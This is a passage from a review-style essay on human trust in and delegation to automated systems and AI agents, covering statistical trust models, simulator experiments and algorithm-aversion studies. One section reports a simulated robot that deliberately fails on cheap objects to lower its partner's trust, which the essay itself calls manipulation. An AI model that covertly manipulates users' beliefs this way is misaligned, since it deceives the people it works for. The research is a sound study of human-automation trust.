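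The delegation rule uses an average estimate of the error rate and doesn't require 95% confidence. Someone who began with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would get that estimate down to 2.5% after only 38 error-free jobs. Requiring 95% confidence makes more sense when a decision to stop checking is hard to reverse. It often is, because a person who stops checking no longer sees most of the errors that would give her a reason to start again.

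A clean record must also be free of errors, not just of noticed errors. If checks catch 13.6% of errors, 120 jobs without a noticed error show only that the true error rate is probably below 18%. Lowering that bound to 2.5% would take almost 900 jobs without a noticed error.

### Why a record may not carry over

All these sums assume that future jobs resemble past ones, that the agent stays the same, and that one result doesn't depend on another.

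A job can become riskier to delegate simply by getting longer. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) points out that if each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For the whole job to succeed 97.5% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.87% of the time. The paper calls its formula an upper bound because errors correlate and cascade. Cascading errors do more damage, but correlation can make a flawless run more likely. If an agent failed at every step in 5% of its runs and at no step in the rest, its accuracy per step would still be 95%, and 95% of its runs would have no errors.

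Small changes in wording or data can also affect an agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, repeating tasks and varying details such as the phrasing of a request or the order of data fields. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. One of their measures is consistency, the average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, although both are 50% accurate. A user can learn which tasks to delegate to an agent only if it is consistent.

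When the model version changes, the old record belongs to a different agent. Suppose the programmer has counted 980 successes and 20 failures when an update cuts the agent's accuracy to 80%. If she keeps adding to the same count, her estimate of its accuracy will still be about 96% after another 100 jobs. She would do better to discount the old evidence heavily or start a new count.

Some recent designs would tie an agent's autonomy to its performance. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would grant autonomy separately for each class of task and automatically withdraw it if results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets its agent read files and edit the user's own workflow without asking, but requires approval for every job the agent submits. Letting a class of actions run unattended would require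 evidence that the agent can perform them reliably without human correction.

When the work stays the same, past records can predict performance fairly well. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) used the earliest 80% of a set of cases to predict how accurately a simulated agent would act without human help on the rest. At one setting the prediction was 67.5% and the result was 63.7%, and the average error over all settings was 3.4 percentage points. That error is still larger than the 2.25-point difference between the programmer's two thresholds, 97.5% and 99.75%.

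When test results may be correlated, more tests without failure can, surprisingly, reduce the confidence an assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, imagine an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. She wants to establish that it fails at most once in 10,000, but she has some doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in this second claim that her starting beliefs allow. It rises at first as tests without failure accumulate, then falls.

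A long run without failures can lower an assessor's confidence because a system that fails independently once in 100,000 uses should fail sooner or later. If it never does, the assessor has to take other explanations more seriously, such as that the tests are too easy or that the people marking them are missing failures. Confidence doesn't fall in this way for software that might contain no faults at all, such as a simple reactor protection system, but doubt about independence still limits how much confidence a clean record can support. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts out 70% confident that the software is perfect and 10% confident that results are positively correlated can never get much above 87%.

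An occasional failure can eventually help the assessor, because a success right after it rules out the idea that every result repeats the one before. The programmer could get some of the same benefit by deliberately planting a few known errors to see whether her checks find them.

### Models fitted to reported trust

Beta-binomial updating describes how a belief should change. Researchers have studied how trust actually changes by asking people to rate their trust in a machine repeatedly as they work with it, then fitting equations to the ratings.

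Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed one such model, OPTIMo, which Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes in full. Participants supervised a robot that steered itself along terrain boundaries, and could take over whenever they liked. OPTIMo represents trust as a number between 0 and 1 and updates it every few seconds. The expected value is

*t*ₖ = *t*ₖ₋₁ + *a* + *g* *x*ₖ + *h*(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁),

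where *x*ₖ is the robot's performance in the current period, also from 0 to 1, and *a*, *g* and *h* differ from person to person. A further equation gives the probability that the person takes over, which is higher when trust is low or has just dropped. The model can therefore work backwards and lower its estimate of trust when someone grabs the controls.

Xu fitted the model to each of 21 participants using their first five sessions, then predicted their trust ratings in the other five. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.16 when the model updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once a session. Predictions correlated significantly with ratings for only a third of the participants, though significance is hard to reach with only five ratings per person.

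In the model fitted to one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed, and fell by 0.0089 for each further period of failure. Xu describes this as losing 38% more trust from failure than he gained from success. But the equation has no term that pulls trust toward the robot's actual reliability. Taken literally, it implies that this man's trust would drift up to the maximum if the robot's performance averaged above about 58%, and down to zero if it averaged less. The model may describe a short session well enough, but it is a poor guide to how much he would trust the robot after a month.

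Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid this by building on beta-binomial updating. In their model each success adds a personal weight *wˢ* to the count of successes, and each failure adds *wᶠ* to the count of failures. Trust is the share of successes in the total. With a machine of constant reliability *r*, it settles at

*r* *wˢ* / (*r* *wˢ* + (1 − *r*)*wᶠ*).

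If the weights are equal, this is just *r*. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78.

They tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, steering four drones while looking for threats in their images. The drones' threat alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072. The error was 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

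The comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang adapted the rival models to use only the drones' performance, leaving out the takeover evidence that OPTIMo was designed to use. Their own model depends on people rating their trust, and its error rose to 0.085 when they gave a rating only every 25 trials.

For most participants, failures had a greater fitted weight than successes, so they lost more trust after errors than an unbiased updater would. Guo and Yang fitted the model to ratings of trust, not estimates of accuracy, so this doesn't show that participants underestimated the drones' accuracy.

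Not everyone's trust followed the drones' performance. Guo and Yang call participants "Bayesian decision makers" if their trust followed performance and then stabilized, "oscillators" if it kept swinging, and "disbelievers" if it stayed low. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout. The model assumes that the machine's ability never changes and that users learn at once whether it succeeded, which is often untrue of an agent that writes code.

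Initial trust also varies. Guo and Yang's participants mostly began with a favourable view of the drones. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model with hidden states of high and low trust to 16 people and estimated a 94% chance that a participant began in the low state. The paper suggests that this was partly because they had seen the robot fail in practice. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of modelling to teams of several people and robots, where trust can also spread as a seller's reputation does.

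### Robots that plan around trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can choose actions that change it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that does this while clearing a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, its human partner can let it continue or step in. The team earns 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if it breaks it, and gets nothing if the person steps in. The partner should therefore let the robot move the glass only if she thinks its chance of success is above 75%. The threshold is 67% for the can, and any chance of success is enough for a bottle because dropping one carries no penalty.

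In the model, trust runs from 1 to 7, and each outcome shifts it by a linear rule with some random variation. The partner's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with a given object increases with trust. She lets it continue with probability

*S*(*b* *r*₊ + (1 − *b*)*r*₋),

where *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the points for success and failure and *S* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 222 people who worked with the robot through videos. It predicted their choices slightly better than a model without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but it also had more parameters to adjust, so this is weak evidence that trust was driving the choices.

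The better evidence comes from testing the plans that the model produced. In an experiment with 201 new online participants, a robot that planned around trust moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a robot that ignored trust started with the glass. People intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can with the robot that planned around trust. With a real robot arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 71% and 100%. But the robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake, and anything that discouraged people from intervening would have raised the score.

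Chen and colleagues then asked what the robot should do if it would break the glass nine times in ten. In simulation, the best plan was to reach for the can first and see whether the person stepped in. If she didn't, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would stop it when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is modest, and no one tested the plan on real people, but it shows that increasing users' trust is a bad goal when the machine is unreliable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found a sharper contrast, in which the simulated teams with the highest trust performed worst.

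Deliberately failing to correct someone's trust is manipulation, even when it is for their benefit. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which a robot that planned around its partner's trust resorted to manipulative behaviour that harmed the relationship in the long run. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) makes the trade-off explicit with an adjustable weight between building trust and influencing what people believe. The manipulation is more excusable in Chen and colleagues' robot, which was an arm that couldn't talk. A robot with a voice could tell its partner that it breaks nine glasses in ten, so she would know to move the glass herself.

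## Simulator experiments with operators of automated systems

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes operators' skill, which a rule comparing a machine's accuracy with a person's treats as fixed. Her examples came mostly from process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong. Taking over is harder than routine operation because something is usually wrong with the process by then. But an operator who has spent months watching has had little practice, so a former expert may perform like a beginner.

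Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argues that when a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check those decisions is an impossible task. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

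Bainbridge's paper is an argument and presents few data, but it includes an anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. If she is right, these operators refused to delegate for reasons that had little to do with how well the automatic controls worked.

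### The pasteurisation plant

Bonnie Muir, a psychologist, was among the first to study such choices as a matter of trust. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir started from a theory about couples in which people first find a partner's acts predictable, then see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. Muir expected trust in a machine to grow in the same order.

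She and Neville Moray tested this with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as output. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk is burnt and wasted. The operator tries to produce as much output as possible, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

John Lee and Moray used a version of the simulation with two pumps and a heater that could each run automatically or by hand. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

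Lee and Moray summarised these ratings in an equation they called a "trust transfer function". *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its main part, which can be written as

*T*ₜ = φ₁ *T*ₜ₋₁ + *A*(*P*ₜ + φ₂ *P*ₜ₋₁),

where *T*ₜ is trust after trial *t*, *P*ₜ is the plant's performance on that trial, and φ₁, φ₂ and *A* are numbers fitted to the ratings. The full model also takes account of whether a pump fault occurred. The term φ₁ *T*ₜ₋₁ gives trust its inertia. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points. If nothing else changes, trust will be 1.8 points below its old level one trial later, 1.1 points below after two, and only 0.2 below after five. Because old events fade in this way, the equation implies that trust in a steadily performing plant will settle at some level, whereas in Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo model it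 could drift to zero or the maximum.

The equation therefore predicts that trust will recover almost completely once a fault is over, but according to Lee and See, it did not. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control missed the evidence that the automatic pump was working again. A model that adjusts trust after every trial, whether or not the operator saw how the pump performed, cannot capture this. However, Jieun Lee cites several later driving studies in which trust recovered fully after a fault.

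When a fault continues, operators' trust falls at first but can recover once they understand the fault and find a way around it. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always runs 10% too fast by setting a lower rate, but can't do this if the pump errs at random. Operators also distrusted only the controller that had failed and continued to trust similar controllers that worked independently of it.

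There is some doubt about what the ratings measured. The instructions told participants they would "assess the plant's performance" by rating its predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling* points out that this wording may have led them to tie their trust ratings closely to performance.

### Trust against self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain when operators used the automatic controls. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with the simulated plant, and in some of them operators also rated their confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. A time-series model based on the two ratings accounted for between 61% and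 87% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers.

Those percentages somewhat overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence, because the model also included each operator's bias toward automatic or manual control. In a later experiment, these biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation. Some of what the model explains is therefore a preference that operators had before they ran the plant.

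Comparing trust with self-confidence is sensible only if both are accurate. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. Giving such people a more accurate picture of the machine would not be enough, since they would still overrate themselves.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, rejected automation they distrusted, and monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. Their most cited result, which Lee and See took up, is that faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and then predictability, whereas Muir had expected predictability to come first and faith last.

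Two replications have cast doubt on that order. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) recreated the simulated plant and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. According to Jieun Lee's dissertation, twelve male students took part, and the analysis covered the nine who didn't crash the plant by letting its vat run empty. After their first experience with the automatic pump, ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in trust, compared with 45% for faith. The second replication, with engineering students, also found dependability the best predictor at most stages.

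Nine people are too few to rank three closely related ratings with much confidence. The two studies differ more clearly in how much participants used the automation. Those in the replication left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, while Muir and Moray's operators did so only 12% of the time. People who hardly use a controller have little to judge it by except faith, which might explain the original result. The replication's average also combines very different behavior, since three participants ran the plant only by hand and another three only on automatic. Lee and See expect such extremes, because an early choice to use or avoid the automation tends to reinforce itself.

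### Which errors do the most damage

The pasteurisation plant experiment had only two faults in 60 trials, so it couldn't show much about different kinds of error. Yang and colleagues studied more frequent errors by giving 75 people a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

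| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparable cases, an error by the aid lowered trust about three times as much as a correct suggestion raised it. Yang and colleagues correctly describe this as a stronger effect of failures, but it doesn't show that people overreacted. An unbiased person who expected the aid to be right 80% of the time would adjust their estimate of its reliability even more unevenly. By the end, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability, so participants had learned to tell a better aid from a worse one in about ten minutes.

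Participants lost more trust in the aid when its mistake led them to a wrong final answer than when they ignored the same bad suggestion. This was poor judgment, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Similarly, a user may lose little trust in an agent that runs a dangerous command if a backup happens to save the data.

An error also seemed to reduce trust more when the participant had known the answer herself (−5.0 against −4.2), but this difference could be due to chance. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues provided better evidence in 2006, with experiments in which errors on tasks that people found easy reduced trust in an aid more than errors on hard tasks did. People may reason that a machine that gets easy cases wrong must be worse on hard ones. That is a fair inference about a human colleague, but the cases that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for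 people.

Lee and See report that people who first encountered a system when it was unreliable trusted and used it less even after it had improved, and that trust was more resilient when a system started well and got worse.

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking its silence as a sign that all is well "reliance", using the latter word in a narrower sense than usual. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

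In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key to report a failure when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of these alarms caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

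Students whose system gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alarm missed failures or students with no alarm. They went along with 35% of the false alarms, while students whose alarm missed failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. The false-alarm system never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even in those periods they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had reduced their reliance on the alarm's silence as well as their compliance with its warnings.

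Misses are not always a better error for designers to favor than false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two alerts in a cockpit simulation with student pilots. One made equal numbers of both errors, and the other gave four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they flew better and judged conflicts between aircraft more accurately.

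The two results are compatible if what matters is how informative an alarm is. In the cockpit study, about 72% of the alerts from the system prone to false alarms were genuine, compared with 56% in the gauge study. Pilots who delayed responding to such an alert could also use the extra time to see where the aircraft were going.

### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Researchers usually estimate that an automated aid must be about 70% accurate before it helps, a figure that Wickens and Dixon published in 2007. Yang and colleagues chose 70% as the lowest reliability they tested because of this estimate.

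Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain how Wickens and Dixon reached the figure of 70%. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2. The line of best fit between the scores and the aids' reliability crossed a score of zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

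This scoring treats a large improvement in a small study as no effect if it just misses statistical significance, so Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Their fitted line put the point at which an aid neither helped nor hurt at 65% reliability. This was similar to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. For example, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance on one visual search task by about three standard deviations, while an aid that was right 80% of the time slightly worsened the performance of people flying a simulated drone.

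Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold without them, so the 70% figure is much less secure than its popularity suggests.

Percentage correct is also a poor measure of an alarm for rare events. If failures occur in 5% of cases, an alarm that never sounds is right 95% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software they wanted to assess, which warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. The software's reliability was above their confidence interval if they counted many of the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the interval if they counted none.

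The threshold need not be the same for every task. People can ignore an aid that tells them nothing, so a bad aid does harm only if they keep following it or it takes up their attention. The amount of harm depends on how well they would do alone and what else they have to do. A programmer choosing an agent would learn more from trying it on her own kind of work than from asking whether it is right more than 70% of the time.

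A good aid doesn't guarantee good results either. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that reported how sure it was and would be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often, far above the threshold in the 70% debate. The study compared people's results with what they could have achieved by combining the aid's judgments with their own in various ways. People did little better than the least efficient methods predicted, and they made much poorer use of the aid than pairs of people made of each other's judgments.

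### Relying too much

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh directly tested Bainbridge's claim about vigilance. They had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed the same for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse than the second at noticing malfunctions the system missed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this "complacency".

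Complacency appeared only when people had other tasks. When they only had to watch the engines, they detected nearly every failure. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so inexperience was not the cause. In another experiment, participants who took the monitoring task back for ten minutes then caught substantially more of the automation's failures. Briefly returning the task to people seems a better remedy than deliberately making a machine fail more often, which Bainbridge had already advised against because operators would stop trusting it.

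In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught 53% of the failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. That doesn't fit the idea of complacency as a character flaw. Moray also objected that someone who misses a failure may have been dividing their attention sensibly. If a system rarely fails and other tasks need attention, the best policy is to check it only occasionally, which means sometimes missing a failure. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that people checked less often than the stakes justified.

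That objection is weaker when the danger is visible. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, even though each command was on the screen when they approved it. The decline resembles the one in Parasuraman's simulator, though the testers had to make a decision about every command and his participants only had to keep watching.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues found that people overtrusted a robot during a staged fire. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. An alarm then sounded, and participants opened the door to find artificial smoke and the same robot pointing the way out. All 26 followed it, including those who had just watched it lose its way, even though they could have left the way they had come in. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and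 most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

This result is hard to reconcile with the pasteurisation plant experiment, where a single fault sharply reduced trust. The participants in the fire had no time to weigh the evidence, and they may have assumed that anyone who built a robot for emergencies had prepared it for one. Operators in the plant could also compare the machine with their own skill, while few people have practised leaving a burning building. The result does not show that the participants would have kept following the robot through a second fire, and some may have doubted that the first was real.

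### What predicts trust across studies

In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the early studies on trust in robots. In the correlational studies, the average correlation between trust and the factors examined was 0.26. In the experiments, changing a factor moved trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, the environment had a moderate one, and there was little evidence that the user's characteristics mattered.

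Ten years later, Hancock and colleagues updated the analysis and reversed the finding about users, because they now found significant predictors of trust in all three categories. Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about AI from 65 articles. The AI's reliability predicted trust, but so did how human it seemed, which is not necessarily related to how well it works. The early result probably reflected how few studies had looked at users, since John Lee had already found in 1992 that personal bias helped to explain who used the automatic controls.

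These averages don't measure how much of people's trust is due to performance in everyday use, because the experimenters chose how much performance varied. Comparing a machine that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time will produce a larger effect than comparing 90% with 95%. The agents a programmer chooses between may differ by less than five percentage points.

The meta-analyses also cover what people said they felt more than what they delegated. More recent experiments, such as the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, record whether people accept each piece of advice, which is closer to delegation but still leaves the final decision with the person. Even in the simulated pasteurisation plant, where the automatic pump acted on its own, the operator sat in front of it and could take back control at any moment. She spent hours on the task, but trusting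 the wrong pump lost her only simulated milk.

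## Experiments on what people do after a system errs

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants commit in advance to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, with no chance to take back control partway through. Participants were paid according to how accurate those forecasts were. The paper's title is now the standard name for choosing a person's judgment over a more accurate algorithm's. Its main finding is that people do this more after seeing the algorithm perform.

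### Five forecasting experiments

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as a business school admissions officer. They read the test scores, work experience and other details of real past applicants, and predicted each applicant's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from this information. One group first made 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

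Most people who had seen neither set of forecasts chose the model, while most who had seen the model's forecasts chose themselves. The reported test statistic implies that people who had seen both sets were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Choosing themselves was a mistake, since the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38.

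The other four studies varied the task, the pay and the alternative to the model.

| Study | People | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Person's extra error | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' success | Oneself | 15% | 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Students' success | Oneself | 29% | No comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers by US state | Oneself | 97% | 13 points |
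| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers by US state | Oneself | 90% | 16 points |
| 4 | 354 | Students' success | Another participant | 15% | 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's. The figures are estimated from the test statistics and are accurate to within a few points. Aversion appears to have been weakest where the model had the largest lead, although Studies 3a and 3b also, unlike the others, used online participants and staked only one forecast.

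In Study 1, 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, and even they were less likely to choose it, by about 33 percentage points. Among people who had seen the model win, the fall was not statistically significant in Study 3a but was clear in Study 3b, a larger repeat that Dietvorst and colleagues ran because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

Their explanation is that people forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. A driver who arrives late after leaving her usual route will probably forgive herself, but if her navigation system suggested the detour, she may stop using it. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that the model was better at weighing information consistently. Expecting a person to improve and a machine to stay the same is a reason to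 treat the machine's error as more serious. That reason was weak in Study 1, where participants got no feedback on the ten paid forecasts and so had little chance to improve.

Participants also estimated how often each set of forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, and their answers complicate this explanation.

| What people in Study 1 had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
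|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who watched the model greatly lowered their estimate of it, and they were right to, because they had started out far too optimistic. Even afterwards, they overestimated it. People who saw only their own forecasts also became more realistic about themselves, but the change was smaller. So these figures don't show that anyone judged the model too harshly.

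People who saw how both they and the model performed still thought, on average, that the model was slightly better, yet most of them bet on themselves. Their confidence in the two was almost identical, at 2.63 out of 5 for the model and 2.66 for themselves, and across the five studies most people who were equally confident in both chose the person. People seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model to choose it, and watching it make mistakes removed that difference. Because they answered these questions after choosing, some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice.

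Study 2 adds some support for this reading. All participants saw both sets of forecasts, but some were paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model because the target made them more confident in themselves. Their confidence in the model was about the same as other participants'.

In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo questioned the word "aversion", since a person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food. She also suggested that people may think they have useful knowledge that the model lacks, such as what sort of student picks a particular subject. Both points fit the results well. Most participants relied on their own judgment because the choice looked close, not because they disliked the model.

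### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a seemingly opposite result, that people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Half the participants read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. On average, participants moved 0.30 of the distance from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to people, and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm, a measure called weight of advice.

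The pattern held for less mechanical tasks. When people predicted where songs would place in the charts, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.21 if it came from other people and 0.37 if it came from an algorithm. When they predicted how attractive, funny or enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date, the weights were 0.26 and 0.38. Algorithm aversion had nonetheless become conventional wisdom, even among specialists. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

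Differences in design explain most of the conflict between the two papers. Nobody in these advice experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model's forecasts also tended to prefer it. Logg and colleagues point this out and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it had found a general dislike of algorithms.

The advice experiments compared the algorithm with other people, while most of the forecasting studies compared it with the participant herself. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task in another experiment, participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker if the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's. People discount advice from anyone, so a person who rejects an algorithm's forecast in favour of her own might have rejected a colleague's as well.

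Some of the evidence that people appreciate algorithmic advice is weaker than it sounds. When 52 students could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from one other student, 75% chose the algorithm, but they may only have expected little from a random student's guess. People who appreciated the algorithm still gave its nearly perfect advice a weight of 0.45, which means they moved less than halfway toward it.

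People's preference for algorithmic advice also has limits. Professionals who regularly made forecasts about national security gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people preferred friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes, and were more willing to have an operation when a doctor recommended it than when a computer did. But in experiments on logic problems, people favoured arguments from an "expert system" even after seeing it err, so seeing mistakes does not always make people reject a system's advice.

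### Beliefs that move at half speed

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked people's beliefs about a machine one answer at a time and found that those beliefs changed too little. If people overreacted to mistakes, their beliefs should have changed sharply after each one.

Researchers told 240 Americans that an AI assistant would help them spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order, for a total of 7,200 trials across the experiment. On each trial, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves. They then saw the AI's answer and the right one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next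 time.

To judge whether people changed their minds enough, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held their initial opinion. They asked each person what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 70% and says they would go up to 73% or down to 63%. Their initial opinion then carries as much weight as nine earlier observations, and beta-binomial updating gives how much they should change their estimate after each later answer.

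On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by only 0.52 of the correct amount. In the example, an error would lower the estimate from 70% to about 66% instead of 63%. Other ways of handling unusable answers to the hypothetical questions gave fractions between 0.47 and 0.49.

People may learn faster than this figure suggests. The main estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, because many people's hypothetical answers were inconsistent or out of range. Any noise in the remaining answers would make the calculated steps less accurate and pull the estimate toward zero. The analysis also pools right and wrong answers, so people may still have reacted more strongly to errors than to successes.

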